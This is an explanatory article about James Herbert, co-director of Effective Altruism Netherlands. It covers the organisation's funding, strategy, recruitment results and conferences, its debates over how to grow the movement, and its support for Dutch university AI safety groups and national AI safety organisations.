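# James Herbert on building effective altruism and AI safety groups in the Netherlands

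## Who James Herbert is and what EA Netherlands does

James Herbert is co-director of Effective Altruism Netherlands (EAN). Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others, and then act on what they find. EAN is the movement's national organisation in the Netherlands. It recruits people, teaches them the movement's ideas and supports local groups, some of which work on the safety of artificial intelligence. Herbert has also argued publicly, mostly on the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, about how the movement should grow, how it should relate to AI safety and who should steer it.

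According to his forum profile, Herbert studied liberal arts in the United Kingdom and philosophy in the Netherlands, then worked as a consultant on EU-funded urban development projects before joining EAN. He came across effective altruism near the end of his philosophy studies, when he had no idea what to do for a living. He says on the movement's website that he was searching online for high-impact careers late one night when he found 80,000 Hours, a London non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Soon afterwards he read *The Life You Can Save* by the philosopher Peter Singer, and concluded that well-chosen donations could achieve more than he had thought possible.

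Herbert has been co-director since 2022, according to *EA Netherlands is recruiting up to two board members*, a notice he posted in 2026. Until 2026 he shared the post with Marieke de Visscher, who signs her forum posts as mariekedev. She had spent more than seven years with EAN as a volunteer, board member and co-director, and Herbert credits her with a large part in turning an all-volunteer group into an organisation with staff. He advertised her job on 1 April 2026, and Ricardo van Mildert has since succeeded her as co-director.

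The public record of Herbert's views consists of forum posts, short comments under other people's posts, and EAN's plans and reviews. He wrote many of the EAN documents with de Visscher, so a reader cannot tell which of them a given idea came from. The fullest account of EAN's results summarises part of an application to renew its main grant, so EAN had a reason to present the year well, although the account also lists targets it missed.

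### Why a movement about charity includes AI safety

Effective altruists start from the observation that some attempts to do good achieve far more than others. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introductory essay on the movement's website, illustrates this with the cost of saving a life. Governments in rich countries are typically willing to spend over $1 million to save one. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500. Anyone who gives equal weight to people near and far therefore has a strong reason to fund the bednets.

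Effective altruists apply the same reasoning when choosing which problems to work on, looking for ones that are large, that few others are working on, and that more effort could help to solve. The essay applies these tests to AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems continue to further human values as they match or surpass human abilities. It compares the possible effect of human-level AI to that of the Industrial Revolution, and describes the worst case as humans losing control of the systems. That outcome would affect everyone born afterwards, which matters a great deal to "longtermists", who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. To show that the problem is neglected, the essay compares the few thousand people researching alignment with the hundreds of thousands, and potentially millions, working to make AI more powerful.

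GiveWell can estimate what a bednet programme achieves, while the argument for AI alignment depends on forecasts about machines that do not yet exist. The essay gives examples of work that might show extra effort would help, including a research centre at Berkeley and alignment teams inside the leading laboratories, but it does not estimate what they have achieved. The argument also depends on the problem being neglected, and that part weakens with every new researcher. Two people can therefore accept all the movement's principles and still disagree about whether to give to malaria charities or retrain as AI researchers.

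Part of the explanation is historical. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study, traces how the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse) and AI safety brought several communities together through channels including career advice and web forums. Herbert himself came in through a career-advice website. In the Netherlands, the connection is almost as old as EAN. In an early strategy post, Remmelt Ellen, then one of EAN's two full-time employees, named three networks it was starting to work with, including a group of volunteers making an online course for future AI safety researchers.

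EAN does both community building and field-building with the same small staff. Community building means recruiting people to effective altruism, teaching them its ideas and helping them act together. Field-building means increasing the number of people and organisations working on one problem. For AI safety, the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* uses a wider definition that also covers "shaping or otherwise improving" the field as an intellectual community. In practice, the two kinds of work differ in who picks the cause. The teacher of an introductory course in effective altruism leaves that choice to the participants, whereas the organiser of an AI safety retreat has already made it.

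### Staff, members and budget

In their review of 2025, Herbert and de Visscher (2026, *EA Netherlands*) describe a two-person team helped by contractors, interns and volunteers. Each co-director worked 80% of full time. EAN advertised de Visscher's post at 60% to 100% of full time, so the current hours may differ. A volunteer board appoints and oversees the co-directors and meets online every quarter.

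EAN spent about €197,000 on its operations over the grant period. Of this, €135,000 went on staff, €20,000 on monitoring and evaluation, €18,000 on marketing, €6,000 on the office, €5,000 on support for organisers, and the rest on events and running costs. The EAGx conference in Amsterdam had a separate budget. EAGx conferences are regional effective altruism conferences that local teams organise with support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the international organisation that also runs the EA Forum. The 2025 edition lasted three days and cost about €181,000.

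Herbert and de Visscher estimate that about 750 people take an active part in the Dutch community. In or around this group, they count about 130 people who are committing through a career change, organising work or a significant pledge, and about 86 who already work in high-impact roles or make substantial donations. Most members are working professionals, and the median age is 32. The Netherlands supplied 5.8% of respondents to the movement's international survey, which would make it the fourth-largest national community, though that share also depends on how willing people are to fill in a survey. The figure of 750 is also rough, and EAN is considering a network study every two years to get a better estimate.

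About 16 local groups are active, with around 40 organisers in total. EAN mentors the organisers individually, meets them every quarter and takes them on a yearly retreat. Excluding staff time, it budgets roughly €125 per organiser for this, so the groups depend heavily on the organisers' own contributions.

The co-working office in Amsterdam has eight workstations. Between 36 and 39 different people used it each month, and on average between 53% and 78% of the desks were full. Regular users work in areas including AI safety, global health, climate, animal welfare and policy. Of the 24 users who answered a survey in September 2025, 17 had received money from funders close to effective altruism. The office thus mainly helps people the movement already supports, which suits a workplace but makes it less useful for meeting newcomers.

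### Where the money comes from

Most of EAN's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of effective altruism, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving funds the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to make grants to professional national and city groups, which CEA does through a programme called Community Building Grants. CEA's *Community Building Grants* page gives the programme's goal as building "flourishing communities" of people who use evidence and critical reasoning to increase their impact. CEA accepts only renewal applications from groups that already hold a grant.

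EAN's other main sources of funding also run through CEA. A CEA events grant paid for the conference. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for part of the office, belongs to EA Funds, which became part of CEA in the summer of 2025. Co-tenants' fees and direct donations add smaller amounts. Herbert and de Visscher planned to start looking for other funders and for earned income in 2026, which would make EAN less dependent on CEA.

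That chain changed during the year, when Naomi N (2026) announced on CEA's behalf, in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, that EA Funds would take over evaluating the grants. EAN is one of eleven grantees, which also include EA Australia and AI Safety India. CEA kept funding the grants and expected no change in the standard that groups must meet. It stopped its regular check-ins with grantees and handed the coordination calls and shared chat space over to them. CEA made these changes because the program was hard to scale, as the best groups work so differently that it could not extract a model for others to copy. Naomi N concedes that grantees will now see less of how funding decisions are made, and that good ideas may go unfunded as a result.

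### The 2024 theory of change

A theory of change is a written account of how an organisation's activities are supposed to lead to the results it wants. Herbert and de Visscher (2024) had worked with EAN's theory of change for more than a year when they published a summary of it, *EA Netherland's Theory of Change*, in May 2024. The summary was based on a 35-page internal document, parts of which had gone out of date.

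They aim to help people in the Netherlands "excel in contributing to the good". Their working hypothesis is that the good is wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The obstacle they name is that the country has too few "highly engaged" effective altruists. To qualify, a person must care about others impartially, at least in part; think very carefully about how best to help; and take significant action, for instance by choosing a job or degree on these grounds or by giving away a substantial part of their income. They don't have to call themselves an effective altruist. The definition sets no thresholds, so two observers could count different numbers of highly engaged people in the same community, and this is the number EAN most wants to raise.

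EAN directs its activities at three groups of people.

| Target group | Activities | Expected short-term result | Expected long-term result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers, or "proto-EAs" | Introductory courses, the EAGx conference, media appearances, online presence, local groups | More involvement in the community | Better knowledge, skills, attitudes and behaviour in helping others |
| Organisers | One-to-one meetings, calls and events for sharing knowledge, annual retreat, the conference, a national chat space | Better community-building skills | Groups that do more to develop their own members |
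| Researchers and practitioners | Co-working office, retreats (for example on AI safety), the conference, planned fellowships | Better skills and wider networks in their own field | Larger contributions to effective altruism and to fields such as AI safety |

The summary leaves out the assumptions that connect one column to the next. Ellen had set out the general ones in his early strategy post. The most basic is that a few employees can achieve more by making others effective than by doing direct work themselves (a multiplier effect). Ellen also assumed that EAN should win people over to effective altruism as a whole, and that it should seek out unusually capable individuals instead of addressing the general public. As a test, he proposed that in its first year EAN should aim for one significant, impact-adjusted change of career or life plans for every €1,000 it spent. The 2024 summary has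 no comparable test, and its answer to the question of how well the work is monitored is "not well enough".

For newcomers, the plan works only if some people who haven't encountered the ideas would be receptive to them, and if taking part then changes what those people do. Herbert and de Visscher had some early evidence. About 60 people had completed the national introductory course in the previous year, and 44% reported feeling at least "a good deal more" inclined towards a higher-impact career. That figure measures only intentions at the end of the course. People who signed up may also have been leaning that way already, in which case EAN would deserve less of the credit.

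EAN assumes that if it looks after organisers, they will look after existing members. In 2024 it offered those members little directly beyond a WhatsApp community, a volunteer confidant and small events at the office, and its directors wrote that this had freed them for work that would otherwise not get done. Drawing on CEA's experience, Naomi N reports that a group's impact depends strongly on the quality of its leader, which supports spending time on leaders. But she also reports that the large majority of the impact of CEA's grant programme came from the money, and CEA has now given up much of the personal support that EAN still offers its own organisers. The comparison is loose because CEA's grantees are professional organisations, while many of EAN's organisers sit on student boards that turn over regularly and may need more guidance.

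EAN assumes that researchers and practitioners who already have the ability and motivation lack colleagues, contacts and somewhere to work. It added this group to its plan after trying to help career switchers, an effort the directors judged not particularly successful. The School for Moral Ambition, whose co-founder Jan-Willem van Putten once sat on EAN's board, had begun to serve career switchers too, so EAN moved its resources into field-building. *EA Netherlands' Annual Strategy for 2024*, a plan for "targeted expansion", had complained that Dutch effective altruists had too few chances to practise their values through work or volunteering (Herbert and de Visscher, 2024), and the move also addressed that complaint. At the end of the theory of change, the directors ask whether EAN has too many activities and answer "Maybe".

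By 2026 Herbert and de Visscher described the theory as largely unchanged, but they had redefined this last group. It now consists of engaged community members who apply effective altruism in their careers and lives, which could include a regular donor as well as an AI researcher. They had also begun to use a new measure of what EAN is trying to build, "community capital". They define it as the sum of members' individual career capital (roughly the skills, connections and standing that let a person achieve things) multiplied by the community's ability to coordinate. Growth can therefore reduce community capital if it weakens coordination. For example, if total career capital rises by 20% while the ability to coordinate falls by 20%, community capital falls by 4%. EAN has not yet quantified either factor.

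## How a national movement should grow

### Organising and mobilising

Herbert thinks effective altruism groups spend too much effort on their most committed members and too little on everyone else. He borrows two terms from research on activism: organisers work closely with a few people so that they can lead others, while mobilisers try to involve as many people as possible and ask little of each. In *James Herbert's Quick takes*, a thread of short forum posts, Herbert (2023) argues for an even blend of the two and says that groups "often do too much organising".

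Herbert's main example is the Tien Procent Club ("Ten Percent Club"), a Dutch group that promotes effective giving and is funded by ticket sales and its founders. It holds one large social event every three months. The biggest drew about 400 people, and the typical guest is a professional in their thirties or forties. Less than two years after the club started, Herbert could trace four pledges to it in the records of Giving What We Can (GWWC), which asks people to promise 10% of their income to effective charities. Two were full pledges and two were trials, which are smaller or shorter. He valued the four at about $44,000 in donations. GWWC now values a full pledge at $15,000 of extra giving and a trial at a tenth of that, which would reduce the total to $33,000. That is a small amount for such large audiences, but the club cost the movement's funders nothing.

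CEA gives groups the opposite advice. In the guidance Herbert quotes, CEA says a central obstacle is the shortage of talented people taking significant action, and it tells organisers to engage their most committed members deeply "rather than just shifting some choices of many people". This makes sense if one person who changes career can achieve more than a hundred who each give a little. A commenter, OllieBase, added that the advice doesn't rule out simple events, since they take less of an organiser's time than elaborate ones. He also suspected that much of the club's success came from being endorsed by Rutger Bregman, a best-selling Dutch writer, and that other groups would struggle to get such an endorsement. Herbert had made the same caveat.

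While collecting examples of CEA's advice, Herbert conceded that it suits universities, where students have spare time and are going through an intense social experience. He thinks it suits professionals less well. Most members of the Dutch community are professionals, and the concession doesn't weaken his case as it applies to them, but it does weaken the case for changing how EAN's many student groups work.

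### How large the Dutch community could be

In November 2023 Herbert asked EAN's WhatsApp community how large the Dutch movement should be. He counted only people who met EAN's definition of highly engaged as members, which requires impartial concern and significant action. Of 28 voters, 24 chose the largest option, more than 1% of the population, or over 170,000 people. Herbert had expected the votes to split between 1,700 and 17,000.

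A commenter, titotal, pointed out that even the movement's critics would welcome more people of that description. Herbert had in effect asked whether it would be good for many people to share the movement's values, not whether EAN should try to recruit them. He then held a second poll on what EAN should prioritise. Of 27 voters, 16 wanted equal effort on growth and depth, six wanted growth, one wanted depth and four didn't know. The result matches Herbert's own view, though both polls counted only members who follow the group chat and chose to vote.

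Another commenter, DavidNash, doubted that the two aims conflict. Someone who cares about animal welfare might want to coordinate a few scientists and funders working on alternative proteins and also welcome many more vegans. Herbert replied that limited staff time means having to choose. In early 2024 he could spend 15% of his time on marketing, to double sign-ups for the introductory course, or spend it developing a Dutch initiative on existential risk.

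In their review of 2025, Herbert and de Visscher estimate the ceiling on membership by looking at other organisations. The Fabian Society, a British socialist society, would have between 1,500 and 2,500 members if it were as popular in the Netherlands as it is in Britain. The Dutch mountaineering association has 80,000. They place a realistic ceiling "somewhere in this range", but the range is too wide to plan with, and its upper end comes from a club that does not ask its members to choose a career based on its principles. Early results from a survey that EAN commissioned from the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggest that between 0.5% and 1.5% of the population, or 89,000 to 267,000 people, have genuinely heard of effective altruism. The winning answer in Herbert's first poll might therefore require more committed members than the number of people in the Netherlands who have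 heard of the movement.

### The 2024 strategy

EAN's strategy for 2024 follows a format from Richard Rumelt's book *Good Strategy Bad Strategy*: a diagnosis of the problem, a guiding policy for dealing with it, and a set of actions that fit the policy. Herbert and de Visscher held about 20 calls with people with a stake in the organisation, then tested a near-final draft on more than 30 organisers.

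They diagnosed four problems. The community had about 700 people, fewer than many student associations. Negative stories about effective altruism, mostly from English-speaking countries, were starting to put off possible Dutch allies. There were too few events for the most engaged members, and too few jobs in which members could do high-impact work. The guiding policy was "targeted expansion whilst maintaining epistemic integrity", meaning EAN would look for people likely to agree with its ideas without lowering its standards of reasoning to attract them. They planned to develop a communications strategy, support young researchers working on global catastrophic risks, use the EAGx conference in Utrecht to encourage new projects, and rely more on volunteers.

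When EAN published the document, it had not yet worked out its plans for communications and research. Of the three main projects, only the conference had numerical targets, and EAN missed at least two of them. It aimed to spend less than €500 per attendee but spent €586. It hoped for 7,000 new connections, but the 380 attendees reported about ten each, or roughly 3,800 in total.

A conference was also an odd way to make the movement bigger. At EAN's 2022 conference in Rotterdam, 38% of attendees had already spent at least 100 hours on effective altruism and only 5% had spent none. When a commenter questioned the emphasis on conferences, Herbert agreed that they deepen the community more than they enlarge it, and said he was unsure that a conference was the best use of the money. The same sum might have funded a talent programme or a small think tank for a year, but EAN had to weigh what looked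 best against "what can we actually get funding for".

### What advertising did for the introductory course

In 2025 EAN focused on reaching more people. It hired one agency to run paid social media campaigns and another to work on its brand, and it rebuilt its website. Instagram's share of applications for the introductory course rose from almost none in early 2024 to between 57% and 73% by mid-2025. Course completions rose from 36 to 87, short of the stretch target of 100.

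The starting point was low, however. EAN's course had produced about 60 graduates between February 2022 and the spring of 2023, so some of the growth in 2025 was a recovery. Applications rose faster than completions. EAN received about 93 applications in 2024, of which 39% led to a completed course. Herbert and de Visscher write that applications then tripled, which would put the completion rate at about 31%. They also write that applications ran at 100 a quarter all year, which would put it at about 22%. EAN spent about €18,000 on marketing over the grant period. Dividing this among the 51 extra completions gives roughly €350 each, excluding staff time.

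The strongest evidence for the campaign is that it drew more complete newcomers, people who had heard of effective altruism but never engaged with its content. Their share of participants rose from 41% to 64%. Applicants also scored higher on EAN's measures of caring about distant others and caring about effectiveness. Herbert and de Visscher argue that the course makes more difference to newcomers, since earlier participants had often spent more than 50 hours on the ideas and might have joined anyway. The share of participants reporting a significant increase in effective donation rose from 53% in 2023 to 75% in January 2026, though these answers are self-reported and newcomers have more room to change.

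Over the same period, participants became less willing to recommend the course. EAN's net promoter score, the percentage of people who give a rating of 9 or 10 minus the percentage who give 0 to 6, fell from +62 in 2024 to +46 in 2025 and +38 in January 2026. Average satisfaction stayed at 9 out of 10. Attendance also became less reliable as the groups grew.

About 400 people in the Netherlands completed an introductory course in 2022, about 200 in 2024 and about 250 in 2025. Each total covers EAN, the local groups and CEA's online course, but the figures are rounded, and groups may not have applied the same attendance rule. Excluding EAN's own course, there were about 164 completions in 2024 and 163 in 2025, so EAN's course accounts for the whole national increase between those years.

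The 2022 peak came from what Herbert calls organising. EAN had just hired two full-time staff, who helped start more than a dozen local groups, and these groups did most of the teaching. This produced more graduates in 2022 than advertising did in 2025. The comparison favours 2022, however, because most of that year came before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's best-known supporters. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*, a progress report for 2025, describes moderate falls in engagement with its programmes through 2023 and 2024, so the Dutch decline was part of a wider one.

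Dutch GWWC pledges fell from 113 in 2024 to 85 in 2025. EAN held a conference in both years, so the drop was not due to the lack of one. The 2025 total consists of 33 full pledges and 52 trial pledges, equivalent to about 38 full pledges under GWWC's weighting. Without the same breakdown for 2024, it is unclear whether the amount of money pledged also fell. The Netherlands still had the most pledges per capita of the movement's major national communities.

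### Wide bridges

Herbert takes his theory of how ideas spread from the sociologist Damon Centola. News can pass between two communities through a single acquaintance, but people usually want to see several others they know change a belief or take up a demanding habit before they do so themselves. Centola calls a link made of many overlapping ties a wide bridge, and argues that new behaviour needs one to spread between communities. A banker who meets one person who gives away 10% of their income learns that such people exist, but may start to consider doing the same if five colleagues do it.

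EAN planned four events on this model for 2025 and held six, but its directors judge that only one worked, an evening on women's empowerment with partner organisations in global health and women's economic empowerment. Of its 26 attendees, 54% were new to effective altruism, compared with 9% at the AI safety co-working days. At least one partner later received more than €100,000 through connections made at the evening. Herbert and de Visscher concluded that an event of this kind needs a professional audience with a shared identity and partners who bring their own networks.

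The share of newcomers shows whether an event reached outsiders, but not whether they formed the overlapping ties that Centola's theory requires or whether anyone changed their behaviour afterwards. About 14 newcomers at one event is also a small basis for a model, though EAN intends to repeat the event.

Centola's advice is also in tension with other parts of Herbert's case. Herbert summarised the advice in six tips in a comment on the review. One is that attracting attention is not enough and can backfire if people hear about a change but see nobody adopting it. Another is that highly connected influencers can block social change, so organisers should "stop looking for special people and instead look for special places". The first tip counts against relying on Instagram advertisements, and the second against relying on a celebrity such as Bregman. Both favour groups whose members meet often.

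### Interviews with 24 participants

EAN commissioned an outside evaluation from Bath Social & Development Research, which uses a method called the Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP). The interviewers do not know which organisation or programme they are evaluating. They ask people what has changed in their lives and why, without mentioning any particular activity, so any credit they give EAN is unprompted. They interviewed 24 people who had engaged with EAN over the previous three to four years.

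Twenty of the 24 (83%) described a clearer idea of what makes work impactful and linked it to EAN's activities. Eighteen (75%) linked EAN to a concrete change in their career or education, often a move into AI safety, and over half had changed how they donate. They gave most credit to a sense of belonging, the introductory course and meeting people in person. They also complained of tension between those who want a small, selective movement and those who want a broad one, anxiety about too many people applying for jobs in the movement's favoured fields, and a "moral burden" from its high expectations.

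The study is better evidence of how EAN helps people than of how often it does. The blinding makes it less likely that people praised EAN to please the interviewer, but it cannot show what they would have done without EAN. People who seek out effective altruism are already thinking about changing their lives, and some would have changed career anyway. A comparison group of similar people who never joined would help to show how many. The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 24 interviews. Even if EAN had drawn the names at random, 18 out of 24 would be compatible with a true figure from about 53% to 90%.

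### The Amsterdam conference

At EAN's December 2025 conference, 57 people took a GWWC pledge, a record for an EAGx event. Herbert (2026) reports in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* that GWWC estimates these pledges will bring in about $2.9 million over the givers' lifetimes, or $436,000 "counterfactually adjusted".

The smaller figure uses CEA's weights. The 26 full pledges count in full and the 31 trial pledges count as a tenth each, for a total of 29.1. Multiplied by $15,000, this comes to $436,500. That is 15% of the headline figure, so GWWC does not credit the pledges with causing the other 85%. The $15,000 is an average for pledges in general, and it measures the difference between taking the pledge and not taking it. Some of the 57 people might have signed online a month later without the booth in Amsterdam. If half of them would have, the conference would deserve credit for about $218,000.

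EAN's annual review and Herbert's post on the conference give different costs. The review puts the total at about €181,000, or €350 for each of the 517 attendees, while Herbert gives €387 each, which comes to about €200,000. The higher total fits better with Herbert's estimate that contractors took about 23% of the budget, because the €46,000 EAN paid them is 23% of €200,000 but 25% of €181,000. On either figure, the conference cost less than the one in Utrecht, where €586 for each of 380 people comes to about €223,000. Attendance was 36% higher than in Utrecht but still below the 650 or more who went to Rotterdam in 2022.

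Herbert first attributed the 59% rise in applications to professional marketing. When a commenter, Joris, asked how he knew, Herbert replied that he could not cleanly attribute the rise, but guessed that marketing explained 30% to 35% of it, with a range of 20% to 50%. The advertisements had persuaded 709 people to leave their contact details, and he assumed that 5% to 15% of them, or 35 to 105 people, went on to apply. EAN's follow-up emails produced only 30 to 40 visits to the application page, so even 35 applications would require nearly all of those visitors to have applied, or others to have reached the page without using the emails. Only about 2% of attendees who answered a survey question on the subject credited Instagram, although Herbert suspects that people who came through advertisements were less likely to fill in the survey.

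### The School for Moral Ambition

The Netherlands also has a rival model of growth, the School for Moral Ambition, which Bregman and his co-founders launched in March 2024. It encourages people to use their careers for good and, much like effective altruism, chooses problems that are large, overlooked and solvable. In the 90 days before the launch, the school gained 13,800 followers on LinkedIn, while EAN gained 137. Herbert told forum readers to look at it if they wanted to see "what making EA enormous might look like". He attributed its growth mainly to a famous founder, a large budget and a willingness to do marketing, though he acknowledged that its message might simply be more popular. Another forum user, NickLaing, warned that excitement on social media fell far short of deep engagement or large donations.

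In January 2025 Chris Leong drew the opposite lesson. He argued that the school shows a mass movement is possible, but also fills most of the gap that a much larger effective altruism would have filled. He thought competing with it for broad appeal would mean watering down the ideas, and he preferred to have two movements with different approaches. Herbert replied that he agreed, and he has since described EAN as the school's "nerdier cousin". But if EAN leaves the general public to Bregman, it has less reason to measure itself against a mountaineering club with 80,000 members. Leong also complained that Bregman downplays AI, so the gap remains open for AI safety.

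### How much to spend on communications

Herbert has continued to argue that the movement should explain itself better. In a 2026 forum comment, he estimated that CEA spent about 4% of its 2025 budget, or $0.8 to $0.9 million, on marketing and communications. He proposed raising this to 10% or perhaps 15%, mostly by moving money from events, which he considers largely internal. He cited the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which spends 11% to 16% of its budget on marketing. EAN's share was about 9%.

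CEA responds that it cannot find the right people for communications work. It began 2025 with one full-time member of communications staff, aimed for seven and ended with three, after five hires and three departures. According to CEA, few candidates combine the skills with enough knowledge of the movement and commitment to its values, and the damage to the movement's reputation makes some of them nervous. Herbert suggested using agencies and contractors, as EAN had done, or paying for communications staff in national groups. EAN's experience supports him on recruitment, where an agency can measure success by counting applications, but offers less guidance on defending a movement's reputation, where mistakes do more harm and success is harder to see.

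*EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, a post by a digital marketer who admits to a likely bias, treats communications and growth as separate jobs. By the marketer's rough count, eight in ten of the movement's advertised marketing and outreach jobs involve writing, media or brand work, and the marketer thinks too few involve measurable recruitment. On that view, CEA should copy EAN's course campaign before it hires more press officers. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a former CEA employee objects to any emphasis on image, arguing that better publicity cannot restore the trust in the movement that FTX damaged, and that building a positive story is at odds with telling the truth. Herbert says he wants constant explanation and "not spin", so that people do not first hear of the movement from its opponents.

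They may well do so now. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a news agency report from November, describes accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour as the movement's ties to AI companies bring it mainstream attention. That strengthens Herbert's case for spending more, but it doesn't solve CEA's hiring problem.

### The plan for 2026

EAN's slogan for 2026 is "build the room before we fill it". Its course is mostly online, and its only regular in-person offering is the Amsterdam office. Apart from the conference, volunteers run most of its other events. Herbert and de Visscher therefore want to put new resources into keeping the people they recruit, while still spending as much on reach. They plan to pilot an in-person course in Amsterdam, make the curriculum more demanding, and time social events so people finishing the course have somewhere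 to go next.

EAN's membership estimates support this. It counted about 700 people in its strategy for 2024 and about 750 in its review of 2025, of whom around 300 had joined during the latest grant period. If those rough numbers are comparable, about 250 people left while 300 joined. The plan brings Herbert closer to the advice he criticised in 2023, since regular meetings and a harder course are ways of organising. But the published plan's only numerical target, 100 course completions, measures recruitment rather than how many graduates stay.

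## Support for Dutch AI safety groups

### What the groups do

Most Dutch AI safety groups began at universities, and their main activity is an introductory course. Participants typically read set texts, discuss them each week with a facilitator and finish with a project. Groups also organise talks, reading groups on research papers, and hackathons, in which small teams try out a research idea over a few days. AI Safety Amsterdam, a group at the University of Amsterdam, also supervises master's theses and has a small team of students working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its answers. The Tilburg AI Safety Initiative concentrates on governance, meaning the laws and institutions that control AI.

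Students could take a similar course online from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. *Why not just send people to Bluedot*, a forum post on field-building, defends local groups by arguing that organisers learn from running them and can move on to harder projects. One example is SPAR, a research programme that student groups at Stanford, Berkeley and Georgia Tech set up and later opened to people outside universities. The post's examples are all successes, so they cannot show how often a local group leads to anything larger.

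Students and young researchers started the groups in at least four Dutch cities. Stoop (2024), in *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, describes how Leonard Bereska and several other PhD students founded the Amsterdam group in 2023, after rapid progress in language models alarmed them. Bereska personally persuaded lecturers to make room for AI safety in their courses. Within a year the group had grown from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students. Jelle Donders founded groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg alongside effective altruism groups there, and spent a gap year on community building with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

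EAN had some influence on how the groups began. It helped start ten effective altruism groups at universities within six months, and Donders's example shows that one organiser can run both an effective altruism group and an AI safety group. Herbert and de Visscher also mention but do not name a local AI safety group that EAN incubated. Most of EAN's help, however, goes to people who are already active. It mentors organisers, holds national AI safety retreats, gives researchers somewhere to work in Amsterdam and introduces people to one another. The groups themselves teach the courses, find supervisors and run the hackathons.

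EAN also hosts talks at its office, not all of them about safety. For one, *AI Policy for the Netherlands*, it invited Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind to present a national strategy. Bakker wants the country to build its own AI models and attract more talent so that it doesn't fall behind. His plan is at least as much about developing AI as about making it safe.

### The coordination forum of 2023

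Until late 2023 the Dutch groups had only sporadic, informal contact. HenningB and Herbert (2023), in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*, describe an attempt to change this through monthly meetings, which they planned to try for two quarters. Groups from universities in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven, Groningen and Utrecht sent one or two representatives each. So did three other organisations:

- the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), whose founders had noticed the same lack of contact across Europe, as they wrote in *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*;
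- the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public more aware of threats to humanity's survival;
- PauseAI, an activist movement that wants to halt the training of the most powerful systems.

Independent researchers and groups focused on AI policy had no representative. HenningB and Herbert also asked local organisers how many people had completed AI Safety Fundamentals, the standard introductory course, and how many had attended a hackathon.

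| City | Course completions | Hackathon attendances |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 162 | 74 |

Delft accounted for three-quarters of the hackathon attendances. Some students may appear in both columns, since those who finished the course could also attend a hackathon, and there is no figure for Eindhoven. Even so, a lack of interest was clearly not the main problem. Donders had recently organised a virtual talk by OpenAI researchers that drew more than 1,500 people at four universities, more than nine times the number who had completed the course.

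The organisers named ten bottlenecks. Four concerned the groups themselves, which had too little organisational capacity, coordinated poorly, did not tell one another about opportunities and had no shared theory of change. Another four concerned people who had finished the course and wanted to continue. They had no clear next step, few practical projects, few academics to support them and few jobs, either in the Netherlands or abroad. The last two were a lack of activism and public awareness, and the media's reluctance to discuss catastrophic risks.

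The forum voted for three objectives. It aimed to have a strategy for approaching established academics by the end of March 2024. By the end of June, it aimed to have tried three activities for course graduates, such as a mentorship programme, and to have held a national event for at least 200 people. Small working groups were supposed to deliver these, but after the second meeting it was clear that members did not have time to contribute much. HenningB and Herbert therefore expected the forum only to share information and discuss problems.

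The forum itself faced the first bottleneck it had listed. Most of its members were volunteers with a group to run, and more meetings would have taken more of their time. To make progress, the Dutch groups needed someone whose job was to work on the objectives.

### From a careers guide to a national organisation

Herbert, de Visscher and HenningB (2025) announced EAN's next contribution in *EA Netherlands' guide to AI safety careers*. It was a guide by EAN volunteers for people who want to work on AI safety without leaving the Netherlands or the EU. It helps people find existing jobs but does not create new ones. Herbert and his co-authors concede that the best opportunities are often in the United States or Brussels, so much of the advice is about gaining useful skills and connections closer to home.

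In March 2025 Herbert co-signed a call for someone to found "AIS Netherlands", a national AI safety organisation. ENAIS led the effort, and the other signatories included the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, a community manager at BlueDot Impact, and Donders. They wanted an executive director for 20 to 40 hours a week who would run courses, give career advice, set up policy fellowships and support local groups in at least nine cities. They hoped to offer €45,000 to €78,000 a year but had not secured the money, and warned that candidates might have to raise it themselves.

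Two organisations have since taken on parts of that job. One is the Dutch Network for AI Safety (DNAIS), which launched at an Amsterdam meet-up it hosted with EAN and BlueDot Impact. BlueDot Impact's event page, *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, lists 37 people as going. According to Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a March 2026 directory, DNAIS works with ENAIS to build a national community, mainly by holding meet-ups and directing people to learning opportunities. ENAIS is behind both DNAIS and the plan for AIS Netherlands, so DNAIS probably came out of that plan, though with a narrower role.

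The other, Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN), grew out of the student group in Groningen. Its director, Alexander Müller, is a master's student in artificial intelligence who previously co-directed that group. In *About Me*, an earlier version of his website, he wrote that he was pushing for more local groups and a national organisation. He founded SAIN with four others in 2026. SAIN's *Over ons* ("About us") describes a foundation with its own board and chapters in Groningen, Amsterdam and Utrecht, which share materials and infrastructure.

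SAIN and DNAIS are separate, but Müller lists DNAIS among SAIN's collaborators, and the people involved overlap. Donders, who now advises the Dutch government on AI strategy, sits on SAIN's advisory board with Teun van der Weij, a co-founder of ENAIS. SAIN does most of the teaching that the founders of AIS Netherlands had in mind, while DNAIS brings people together. EAN still offers retreats, office space and contacts. Herbert helped make the case for a national organisation, but students in Groningen and their partners in other cities built the one that now runs chapters and courses.

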